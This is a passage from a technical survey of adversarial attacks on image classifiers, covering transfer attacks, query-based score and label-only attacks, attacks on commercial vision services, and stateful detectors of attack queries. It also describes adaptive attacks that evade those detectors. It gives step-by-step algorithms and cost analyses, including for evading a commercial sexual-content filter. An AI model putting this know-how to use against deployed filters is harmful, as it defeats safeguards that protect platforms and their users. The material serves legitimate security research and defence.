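| Basic ensemble | four surrogates | 99.4* | 100.0* | 32.2 | 43.4 | 20.6 |

Older methods such as momentum and SGM transfer reasonably well to VGG-16 but poorly to the transformer. The strongest attacks eliminate much of that difference.

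The success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the victim would have given without an attack. That probably explains why the adversarially trained model's rate stays near 40% under every weak attack in the table, since most of those errors are likely to be ones it would make anyway.

The benchmark's published averages also need care because they include the surrogate. The basic iterative method averages 27.7% over all thirteen models but only 21.7% over the other twelve, well below FGSM's 28.7% on the same twelve. The problem is larger for ensembles, where four of the thirteen models are surrogates. The basic ensemble's published average is 66.8%, but it averages 52.2% on the nine models it did not attack directly, still nearly twice the 27.7% that the momentum method achieves on those nine with ResNet-50 alone.

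Some published methods fail to beat older baselines. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which change how the attack sets its momentum and step size, have average success rates of 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. AI-FGTM also does worse than plain momentum, which averages 38.3%. Several transformation attacks do worse than DEM, a simple extension of DIM that averages over different resizing factors. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, including papers that tested a transformation attack only against gradient methods, which are usually weaker.

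Their own comparison equalises the number of steps but not the amount of computation. An attack that averages twenty gradients per step uses about twenty times as much computation as plain momentum, which may explain part of its advantage. They recommend that researchers report how much computation each attack uses. They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because many studies use unrounded pixel values that such files cannot store.

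#### Aiming at a chosen class

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps. The table shows the percentage of images that each model assigned to the target class.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU, matches a crop's features to the image's | 100.0 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Logit, raises the target's score | 57.2 | 22.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| CFM, mixes in features of unaltered images | 99.1 | 54.2 | 21.6 | 0.2 |
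| Everywhere, attacks many local regions | 99.8 | 64.2 | 23.0 | 0.2 |
| L2T, learns which transformations to combine | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 0.2 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 19.7 | 13.0 | 45.2 |

Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best targeted transformation attack and say that methods built for targeted attacks generally beat untargeted ones. Their table contradicts the second claim for the best methods, since L2T, which they list as untargeted, does better than Everywhere on every undefended victim model.

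In L2T's results, an attack on ResNet-50 can make VGG-16 choose the intended class out of a thousand on four images in five, so the two networks must share many features of the target classes. SU succeeds on every image for the surrogate but on only 6.2% for VGG-16, which shows that an attack can reach the target without using those shared features. Targeted transfer therefore seems to be usually poor largely because the search for a perturbation misses the shared features, at least between undefended convolutional networks.

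A basic ensemble of four convolutional surrogates produced the target class on less than 1% of images for each of the four transformers. MBA, which samples many versions of a surrogate instead of using a few fixed ones, reached 14.8% on ViT and 52.3% on another transformer, Swin.

Adversarial training stopped nearly all targeted transfer except by OPS, which reached 45.2% on the adversarially trained model. No other attack exceeded 0.3%. It is unclear why OPS did so much better on this model than on the undefended VGG-16.

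### When the victim has a defence

Most transfer studies use undefended surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked whether an attacker gains by knowing that the victim has a defence. They gathered 190 models, dropped nine that did not work with every attack, and ran nine untargeted attacks on the rest. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

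The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the victims' error rates. The defended surrogate is the one with the median robustness.

| Victims | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

In all four cases, attacks transfer better when the surrogate matches the victim in being defended or undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an undefended surrogate raised error by 4.6 percentage points, while the best with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. Studies that use only undefended surrogates therefore underestimate the threat to defended models. The victims still averaged about 70.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, which is close to what only the best models on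 RobustBench keep under white-box attack.

These results limit an earlier finding by Tramèr and colleagues. Adversarially training one of their MNIST networks increased the distance between its decision boundary and the undefended network's only from 0.32 to 0.63, and their perturbation budget of 5 was easily large enough to cross both boundaries. At the much smaller budgets used by Fenaux and colleagues, examples from undefended surrogates have almost no effect on defended models.

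The smaller budget also matters for transfer between undefended models. On ImageNet at 4/255, OPS caused an error rate of 68.0% on undefended victims, slightly below the 71.1% of Admix, an older transformation attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, at 16/255, OPS was far ahead of Admix on ViT, with 90.6% against 32.5%. The two studies used different surrogates and victims, so the budget may not be the only cause, but a ranking from one setting need not hold in another.

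The defended surrogate's robustness mattered little. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten surrogates of increasing robustness and found that its correlation with each attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. One attack, LGV, also worked well from a defended surrogate against undefended victims. LGV keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate, which may undo the defence.

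#### The price of disclosure

Knowing which surrogate to use helps an attacker, so a defender might want to keep its defence secret. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game between attacker and defender. The table gives the error rate, in per cent, that the VNI-FGSM attack causes on ImageNet for each pair of choices.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
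| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces that its model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes 36.41% error. A defender that keeps its choice secret can do slightly better by randomly deploying an undefended model 21.5% of the time. The expected error is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than with disclosure.

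Disclosing whether a defence was in use hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points. If the attacker can also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure has no effect on CIFAR-10 and hurts the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet. The effect is small because an attacker can guess that a sensible defender will usually use a defence. The calculation ignores attackers with other kinds of access, against whom deploying an undefended model a fifth of the time would be a serious mistake. It shows that secrecy can help in principle, but gives defenders little practical reason to hide whether they use a defence.

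### Estimating the risk in advance

A company testing its model against transfer attacks doesn't know which surrogate an attacker will use. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined whether the similarity between two convolutional networks can predict the success of attacks transferred between them. It measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that compares which inputs each network represents as alike when both are given the same set. A decision-tree model predicted the success of transferred black-box and Carlini and Wagner attacks with a reported accuracy of over 90%, but the result did not extend to every attack in the study.

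Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a testing procedure based on CKA similarity scores. Since no one can try every surrogate, they recommend testing at least one that is similar to the target model and one that is dissimilar, then using regression to estimate the risk from the results. Most pairs of convolutional networks have a CKA score between 0.32 and 0.57, so they suggest 0.55 as the threshold for "similar" and 0.35 for "dissimilar". They expect dissimilar surrogates to reveal different weaknesses, but do not test this.

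Unlike the attacker, a company has access to its own model's gradients, so it can directly compute their cosine similarity with those of any candidate surrogate. Demontis and colleagues note that this is very fast because it does not require running an attack. This check would not cover an attacker who trains a surrogate on the answers of the company's model, since the company cannot know in advance what that surrogate will look like.

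## Attacks that use only the model's answers

An attacker who can send images to the victim model and read its answers does not need a surrogate model. Some victim models return a score for every class, and others return only the top label. In both cases, queries are the main resource the attacker uses.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let F(x) be a loss that the attacker can compute from the scores and wants to lower, such as the true class's lead over its best rival. The attacker can estimate its gradient one value at a time with a two-sided difference,

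∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + heᵢ) − F(x − heᵢ)]/2h,

where eᵢ changes only the i-th value and h is small. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries. At ten queries a second that is about 15 hours, and an iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step.

ZOO (2017), short for "zeroth order optimization", uses these differences to estimate the derivatives for a small random batch of values at each step, and updates only those values. It can also search for a lower-resolution perturbation, such as 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarge it to fit the image. That leaves 3,072 values, so a full set of differences takes 6,144 queries. ZOO still needs many queries, partly because it looks for the smallest perturbation. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) note in *Square Attack* that such attacks need far more queries than attacks that only have to keep the perturbation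 within a fixed size limit.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used against image classifiers in 2018, change all the values at once in random directions. The attacker averages the loss over Gaussian noise around the image:

F̄(x) = E[F(x + σu)] = ∫ F(z) p(z − x) dz.

Here u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, σ sets the size of the noise, and p is the density of σu. In the integral, x appears only in the density, so the attacker can differentiate F̄ without differentiating F. The gradient of the density with respect to x is p(z − x)(z − x)/σ², which gives

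∇F̄(x) = (1/σ) E[F(x + σu) u].

The attack estimates this from n random directions and tries each one forwards and backwards:

g = (1/2σn) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Subtracting the two losses removes their common part, F(x), which would otherwise add noise to the estimate. The attacker then uses g in place of the true gradient in PGD.

Where F is nearly linear, n pairs of queries give a cosine of about √(n/(n + d)) between g and the true gradient for an image with d values. For the 299 × 299 image, fifty pairs, or 100 queries, give a cosine of 0.014. As with a surrogate's gradient, an L2 step along g then has 1.4% of the effect of an equally long step along the true gradient. A small cosine can be enough because the perturbation budget is often much larger than the smallest perturbation that works. If the budget is fifteen times that size, a cosine of 1/15 is enough, which by the formula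 takes about 1,200 pairs, or 2,400 queries.

The bandit attack (2019) saves queries by assuming two things about the gradient: it changes little from one step to the next, and neighbouring pixels have similar values. The attack keeps a running guess v and updates it as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u that is constant within square tiles of the image.
2. Query the loss a short way along v + δu and along v − δu, where δ is a small number.
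3. Shift v towards whichever of the two did better, in proportion to the difference.
4. Move the image along the new v.

Each round uses two queries. With 50 × 50 tiles, the attack estimates 7,500 values instead of 268,203, but it misses any variation in the gradient within a tile.

### Trying a change and keeping it if it helps

An attacker can also work without a gradient. SimBA (2019) takes a list of perpendicular directions, such as single pixels or low-frequency wave patterns, and goes through them in random order. It adds a small step along each direction and keeps it if the true class's probability falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to the next direction. Because the directions are perpendicular, the L2 length of the perturbation grows only with the square root of the number of steps kept. With steps of 0.2, the perturbation reaches a length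 of 5 after 625 kept steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues criticize this design because every step is small and no later step can undo a bad one.

Their own Square Attack makes large changes and can revise them. The L-infinity version works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour of each stripe to +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and give the whole square that perturbation.
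3. Query the victim. Keep the change if the true class's lead shrinks, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the victim errs or the queries run out.

Every value in the perturbation therefore stays at the edge of the budget throughout the attack, except where clipping to the valid pixel range reduces it. Successful L-infinity perturbations usually lie at this edge. The first squares each cover 5% of the image, or 67 × 67 pixels on a 299 × 299 image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area eight times, leaving squares of about 4 × 4 pixels.

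Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the squares by noting that convolutional networks process an image with small filters that slide across it. A filter's output changes most when the perturbation covers every pixel under the filter. For a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. For example, 36 pixels arranged 6 × 6 contain 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, while 36 pixels arranged 3 × 12 contain 10. In a test on ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels instead of squares raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339. Starting from random noise instead of the stripes raised the median from 11 to 26.

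The table compares attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per image. Success rates are in per cent, and the medians cover only successful attacks. SignHunter changes every pixel value by +ε or −ε and flips the signs in progressively smaller blocks.

| Budget | Attack | Inception v3, success | Median queries | ResNet-50, success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
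| L-infinity 0.05 | Bandits | 96.6 | 218 | 98.6 | 136 |
| L-infinity 0.05 | SignHunter | 99.0 | 95 | 99.9 | 39 |
| L-infinity 0.05 | Square | 99.7 | 24 | 100.0 | 11 |
| L2 5 | Bandits | 90.2 | 660 | 93.2 | 392 |
| L2 5 | SimBA, wave patterns | 64.5 | 564 | 87.3 | 467 |
| L2 5 | Square | 92.9 | 385 | 99.3 | 170 |

On a third network, VGG-16, Square Attack needed a median of one query under L-infinity, so the random stripes alone were usually enough. All three networks were undefended. The limit of 0.05 also allows each pixel value to change by about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with the usual 4 for robust ImageNet models.

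Averaging queries over only the successful attempts makes an attack that fails on hard images look more efficient than it is. Under L2, SimBA's successful attacks on Inception v3 averaged 651 queries, compared with 1,100 for Square Attack, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images. On the images that all three L2 attacks fooled, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

Square Attack can also expose defences that have misleading gradients, as its results within AutoAttack showed. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an L2 budget of 2 to attack the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity perturbations. White-box PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 59.8%, while Square Attack, using only scores, reduced it to 16.7%. Bandits and SimBA, which also use only scores, left accuracy at 80.1% and 87.6%. Attacks that estimate the gradient from scores,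 as Bandits does, can be misled by the same faulty gradients. SimBA does not estimate gradients, so its poor result shows that avoiding them does not guarantee success.

### When the victim returns only a label

When the model returns only labels, the attacker's loss is a step function that is 0 while the label is right and 1 once it is wrong. Small changes to the image almost never change the loss, so finite differences are almost always zero. The same happens with a decision tree, even when it returns scores.

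The attacker can still find where the label changes. It must change somewhere on the line between the original image and any misclassified one, and each query at the midpoint halves the interval that contains the change. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. Lowd and Meek used this search on spam filters in 2005, but they could rely on a linear boundary.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) walks along the boundary of a deep network:

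1. Start from a misclassified image, such as random noise. For a targeted attack, start from a photograph of the target class.
2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance from the original unchanged.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
4. Query the victim. Keep the new image if it is still misclassified, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Adjust the step sizes to the share of recent steps that succeeded, and repeat.

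If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps stay on the wrong side. When far fewer do, the step is too long. The attack is simple and eventually gets close to the original, but it wastes queries because rejected steps don't help it choose the next direction.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, uses the rejected points too:

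1. Start from a misclassified image and bisect the line to the original, stopping just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query B points at a small distance from there in random directions u. Let φ be +1 if the point is misclassified and −1 if it isn't.
3. Average φu over the B points. This estimates the normal, the direction that leads most directly away from the boundary.
4. Step along the estimated normal, halving the step until the new image is misclassified.
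5. Bisect towards the original again, and repeat with more random directions.

The average in step 3 works because, if the boundary is locally flat, φ is the sign of u's component along the normal. Multiplying u by φ makes that component positive every time, while the components along the boundary are positive as often as negative and tend to cancel.

A two-dimensional example shows why stepping away from the boundary helps bring the image closer to the original. The original is at (0, 0) and the victim misclassifies every point where x + y is at least 2, so the nearest adversarial point is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. If the first bisection ends at (2, 0), the distance is 2. A step of length 2 along the normal leads to (3.41, 1.41), and bisecting from there towards the original gives (1.41, 0.59), at a distance of 1.53. Another round, with a step of 1.08, reduces the distance to 1.45.

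When the number of queries B is much smaller than the input dimension d, the cosine between the estimated normal and the true one is about 0.8√(B/d). With 100 queries on a 299 × 299 image, that is 0.015, slightly higher than NES gets from 50 pairs of score queries. At a flat boundary, a label is therefore about as useful as a score for estimating the normal. Label-only attacks need many queries for other reasons. They must first reach the boundary and then keep returning to it, and they start from an image that may look nothing like the original.

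### Distance as a function of direction

The OPT attack (2018) gives the attacker a smoother loss to minimise. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the boundary along θ. Unlike the label, which changes abruptly, g usually changes gradually as θ turns. In the example above, g is 2 along the horizontal axis, 1.73 at an angle of 10 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees. OPT measures g by bisection and minimises it with finite differences in random directions, as NES does with scores. However, each value of g takes several queries because it requires a whole bisection.

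Sign-OPT (2019) avoids most of the bisections by checking only whether a small turn makes g larger or smaller, which takes one query. If the image at the old distance along the new direction is misclassified, the boundary is closer in that direction. Starting from the horizontal axis, the attacker would test the point at distance 2 along the 10-degree line, find it misclassified, and know that turning that way helps. The attack averages the signs of these changes over many random turns to decide how to change θ.

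RayS (2020) is designed for L-infinity and considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. It flips the signs in one block of the image at a time, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones. For each flip, it makes one query at the current best distance to check whether the flip could help, and bisects only if so. Like Square Attack and SignHunter, it replaces gradient estimation with a search over signs.

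How close these attacks get to the original image depends on how long they run. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) measured the median L2 distance that SurFree, a label-only attack without a surrogate, reached on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The paper gives some queries more weight than others. In the first row of the table, the more heavily weighted queries count double, so a weighted total of 1,000 corresponds to between 500 and 1,000 queries.

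| Weight of an expensive query | Cost 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 34.7 | 21.3 | 18.2 |

In the first row, doubling the cost from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts the distance by a third, while the last 5,000 units cut it by only 0.4. For a 224 × 224 image with values between 0 and 1, a distance of 9.3 is a root-mean-square change of about six steps out of 255, and a distance of 2.5 is a change of less than two steps. The bottom row shows how much the attack depends on making the expensive queries freely.

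### Starting from a surrogate's gradient

A surrogate can replace much of this searching. By the NES formula, an attacker needs about 36,000 queries on a 299 × 299 image to estimate a gradient that has a cosine of 0.25 with the victim's. If the surrogate's gradient happens to have that cosine, the attacker can use it without querying the victim.

The simplest hybrid makes an adversarial example on the surrogate and submits it to the victim. If the example fails, a score-based attack can continue from there. If it succeeds but the perturbation is too large, a label-only attack can start from that image, which is much closer to the original than random noise. Other hybrids use the surrogate throughout the search. PRGF draws random directions as NES does, but biases them towards the surrogate's gradient, and relies on that gradient less when the victim's answers show that the two models differ.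 *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogates in attacks that search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest.

Two more hybrids search a smaller space. BASES attacks an ensemble of surrogates and adjusts the weight of each according to the victim's answers, so with ten surrogates it searches over ten numbers. TREMBA trains a generator on the surrogates, then uses NES to search over the short codes that the generator turns into perturbations.

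*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) compared 29 query attacks, and hybrids did best. Against an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, MCG, another hybrid, was the strongest attack that used scores, and PRGF came close. CISA, which also uses a surrogate, was the strongest that used only labels. Among the random searches, Square Attack did best with scores and RayS with labels. However, query counts favour hybrids because they leave out the effort of obtaining the surrogate. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this effort is particularly great for models as large as those trained on ImageNet.

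### Newer architectures and defended models

Zheng and colleagues also compared how hard the target models were to fool, dividing each attack's average number of queries by its success rate. For most attacks, the recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-T and the transformer ViT-B/16 were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The researchers attribute this to smoother decision boundaries, but they plotted those boundaries around only three random images.

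Some of the difference may come from the attacks. Square Attack's stripes and squares were chosen with convolutional filters in mind. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that its attack, RIBA, had a much lower median query count than Square Attack on a vision transformer, and attributes this to Square Attack's starting pattern. On Inception v3, a convolutional network, Square Attack did very well with few queries, but RIBA did better on the hardest images.

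Adversarial training makes a much larger difference. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. On an undefended ResNet-50, BASES succeeded on 81.1% of images and TREMBA on 89.6%. The next table gives success rates, in per cent, on adversarially trained models. Square Attack and SignFlip, a label-only attack that randomly flips the signs of a few values in the perturbation, could make up to 1,000 queries per image. BASES and TREMBA used undefended surrogates.

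| Defended victim | AutoAttack, mostly white-box | Square | SignFlip | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 4.60 | 2.36 | 4.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 4.29 | 2.83 | 3.56 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 8.56 | 1.42 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Swin-L, a transformer | 25.98 | 8.65 | 1.65 | 1.26 | 1.25 |

The hybrids go from excellent on undefended models to almost useless on defended ones, as pure transfer from undefended surrogates did in the tests by Fenaux and colleagues. Square Attack doesn't rely on a surrogate and does best of the four, but it still finds only about a third of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. A limit of 1,000 queries is low, so these figures don't show what an attacker could do with more. Extra computation helped the hybrids little. With four times the budget, BASES reached 2.56% on the defended ResNet-50 and TREMBA reached 5.24%.

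Better surrogates helped more. When Djilani and colleagues added adversarially trained models to BASES's ensemble, the attack's success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square Attack's. One of the added models was Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L with the same defence, so an attacker with less suitable surrogates might gain less.

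## Attacks on commercial prediction services and the detection of queries

Researchers usually run query attacks against models on their own computers, where they know the input format, get a score for every class and pay nothing per query. Commercial services are harder to attack. A service may resize or compress an image in an undisclosed way before classifying it. It may return only a few labels, with scores that don't add up to 1, or just a coarse rating. It also takes ordinary image files, which can't store the very small changes that many attacks rely on.

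Queries also cost money, and the operator can limit their rate or close the account. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's Cloud Vision service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries at the time and allowed at most 1,800 queries a minute. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries for one targeted example, which would have cost about $22 on Google's service. A label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries, which would have cost almost $490 and taken about three hours.

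### Training a substitute from a service's labels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, avoided a separate search for every image. They used their queries to train a surrogate, which they call a substitute, and then made all their adversarial examples on it. The attacker needs only the victim's labels and a few images of the right kind:

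1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send the images to the service and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. For each image x, create a new one, x + λ·sign(∇F_c(x)), where c is the label the service gave x and F_c is the substitute's output for that class.
5. Add the new images to the set and repeat from step 2.

With λ = 0.1, step 4 raises or lowers every pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white. This moves each image in a direction where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the service's labels for the new images show where the substitute's decision boundary is wrong. When Papernot and colleagues queried the victim with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

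Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images lead to 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The attacker can slow this growth by extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds made the substitute agree with the victim more often.

The first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained and hosted networks. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST digits, and the service trained a classifier that was 94.97% accurate without revealing its design. A substitute whose training started from 150 MNIST test images reached only 81.20% accuracy, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on the substitute. It misclassified 78.72% when the starting set was instead 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.

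They then attacked models that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each hosted model misclassified. The last row gives the results with both refinements.

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
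| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |
| 2,000, refined | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |

These results show that an attacker does not need the victim's scores or training set, but the targets were easy. All three models classified handwritten digits, and the budget of 0.3 allowed plainly visible changes. Amazon's model was a form of logistic regression, which FGSM fools easily once the attacker knows the signs of the weights. The Amazon and Google models also misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits.

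Attacks using a substitute also bypassed defences that hide gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a network of their own on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM examples computed on the network itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while those computed on a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. Training the network with a budget of 0.3 reduced the substitute attack's success rate to 1.31%.

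### Later tests on commercial services

Liu and colleagues tried transferred examples on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, in 2016. In 2018, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision using only the partial scores it returned. Both results apply to the services as they were then, and the operators may have replaced the models since.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the few label-only attacks on commercial systems had used only three to five images each because of the expense. They attacked a commercial detector of sexual content with 200 images. The detector rates each image from 1 to 5, and they counted images rated 4 or 5 as flagged.

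RayS reached a median L-infinity distance of 32/255 after 172 flagged queries, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the changes were noticeable. Debenedetti and colleagues think whole-number colour values made this detector harder to evade than their laboratory models. With ordinary image files, RayS can't detect a reduction in distance smaller than 1/255.

### Watching the sequence of queries

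Query attacks test many small changes to a picture, so the service receives long runs of nearly identical pictures. A **stateful** defence stores a compact description of each query and raises an alarm when new queries are too similar to earlier ones.

Chen and colleagues built a detector that uses a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers. They trained the network to give nearly the same numbers to an image and its shifted, rotated or brightened copies. For each new query, the detector averages the distances to the 50 most similar stored queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the operator closes the account and the detector deletes its stored queries.

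The Boundary Attack set off 288 alarms for each adversarial example, and label-only NES set off 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest possible rate for a detector that must store 50 queries before it can raise an alarm. An attacker would need a new account after each alarm.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. At that rate, an honest user who sent 10,000 varied images would cause about ten false alarms, and a single alarm is enough to lose the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Real users may also send several frames of the same video, which look much more alike than random training images.

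An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise each query, for instance by changing the image's brightness, which often doesn't change the label. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding and tested it on their own defence. Their best version, which used a neural network to alter the images, succeeded 76% of the time and reduced the alarms to 97 per example. If an attacker could tell when an alarm was coming, they could avoid it by filling the store with unrelated images. Doing this 97 times with a store of 10,000 queries would take about 970,000 queries and cost roughly $1,500 at 2019 prices.

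The detector cannot catch a transfer attack that sends the service only the finished example. But training a substitute on the service's answers leaves a record of queries. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a similar defence called SEAT could force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

#### Blacklight

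Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that attackers can easily get new accounts. Their detector therefore compares queries from all users and rejects suspicious ones without closing anyone's account. It works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, which removes many tiny changes.
2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and take every run of 20 neighbours.
3. Convert each run to a code with a secret one-way function, so that an attacker can't predict the code.
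4. Sort the codes and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of codes with an earlier one.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of them, so on average fewer than one of the 50 codes in the fingerprint comes from an affected run.

Blacklight detected four of the five tested attacks after two to six queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of another class, took more queries, but fewer than 40 on average. When the service rejected every detected query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the detector of Chen and colleagues, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded, and the detector flagged fewer than 2% of queries. The comparison is not entirely fair, because that detector clears its stored queries after each alarm, so it can't flag more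 than one query in 51, and because its designers intended the service to close an account after each alarm.

The operator chooses how many shared codes trigger a rejection, using the training data to meet a target false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues' analysis predicts a rate close to zero if honest users' images differ in most of their codes. Users who send near-copies could still set off false alarms, but they would lose only the rejected queries.

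#### Attackers adapt, and defenders reply

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested attacks that adjust their search to the detector and draw a new query when it rejects one. The 0% attack success rate originally reported for Blacklight held for unmodified attacks, but adapted versions of HopSkipJump succeeded 50% of the time in one test and 77% in another, using about 27,600 and 31,500 queries. Blacklight therefore made attacks longer but did not stop them. Against PIHA, another stateful detector, adapted versions of a different label-only attack succeeded 95% and 100% of the time.

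Detectors that look only at similarity have to ignore moderately similar queries to avoid false alarms, and adapted attacks exploit this. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a detector that also checks how the model's class scores change from query to query, which lets it treat less similar queries as suspicious. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for other leading detectors. Even 6% is far above the 0.1% that Chen and colleagues aimed for, although the tests may have used very different legitimate traffic.

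### When flagged queries cost more

Many security systems look for bad content, such as malware or banned images. Uploading a harmless picture to a social network costs the attacker almost nothing, but a picture that the filter catches may cost them the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those the filter catches, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

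Papers usually report only the total number of queries, Q_total. The next table gives the median number of total queries and of flagged queries for label-only attacks on an ImageNet network. A query counts as flagged if the network assigns it the original class. Each attack ran until its median distance from the original images reached 10 under L2 or 8/255 under L-infinity.

| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
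|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 |

The filter would flag at least half of the queries in every attack. If each flagged query led to a ban, even RayS would use up 244 accounts on a typical image.

Bisection finds the boundary quickly, but the filter flags about half of the midpoints. An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by starting from an image that passes the filter and moving towards the original in small steps until the filter flags an image. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flag, then go back one step and continue in small ones.

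Suppose the boundary may lie at any of 10,000 positions and an ordinary query costs 1. The last three columns of the table below give the approximate total cost for three values of c_flagged.

| Search | All queries | Flagged | c_flagged = 10 | c_flagged = 1,000 | c_flagged = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 14 | 7 | 84 | 7,014 | 700,014 |
| Large steps, then small | up to 200 | 2 | 220 | 2,200 | 200,200 |
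| Small steps only | up to 10,000 | 1 | 10,010 | 11,000 | 110,000 |

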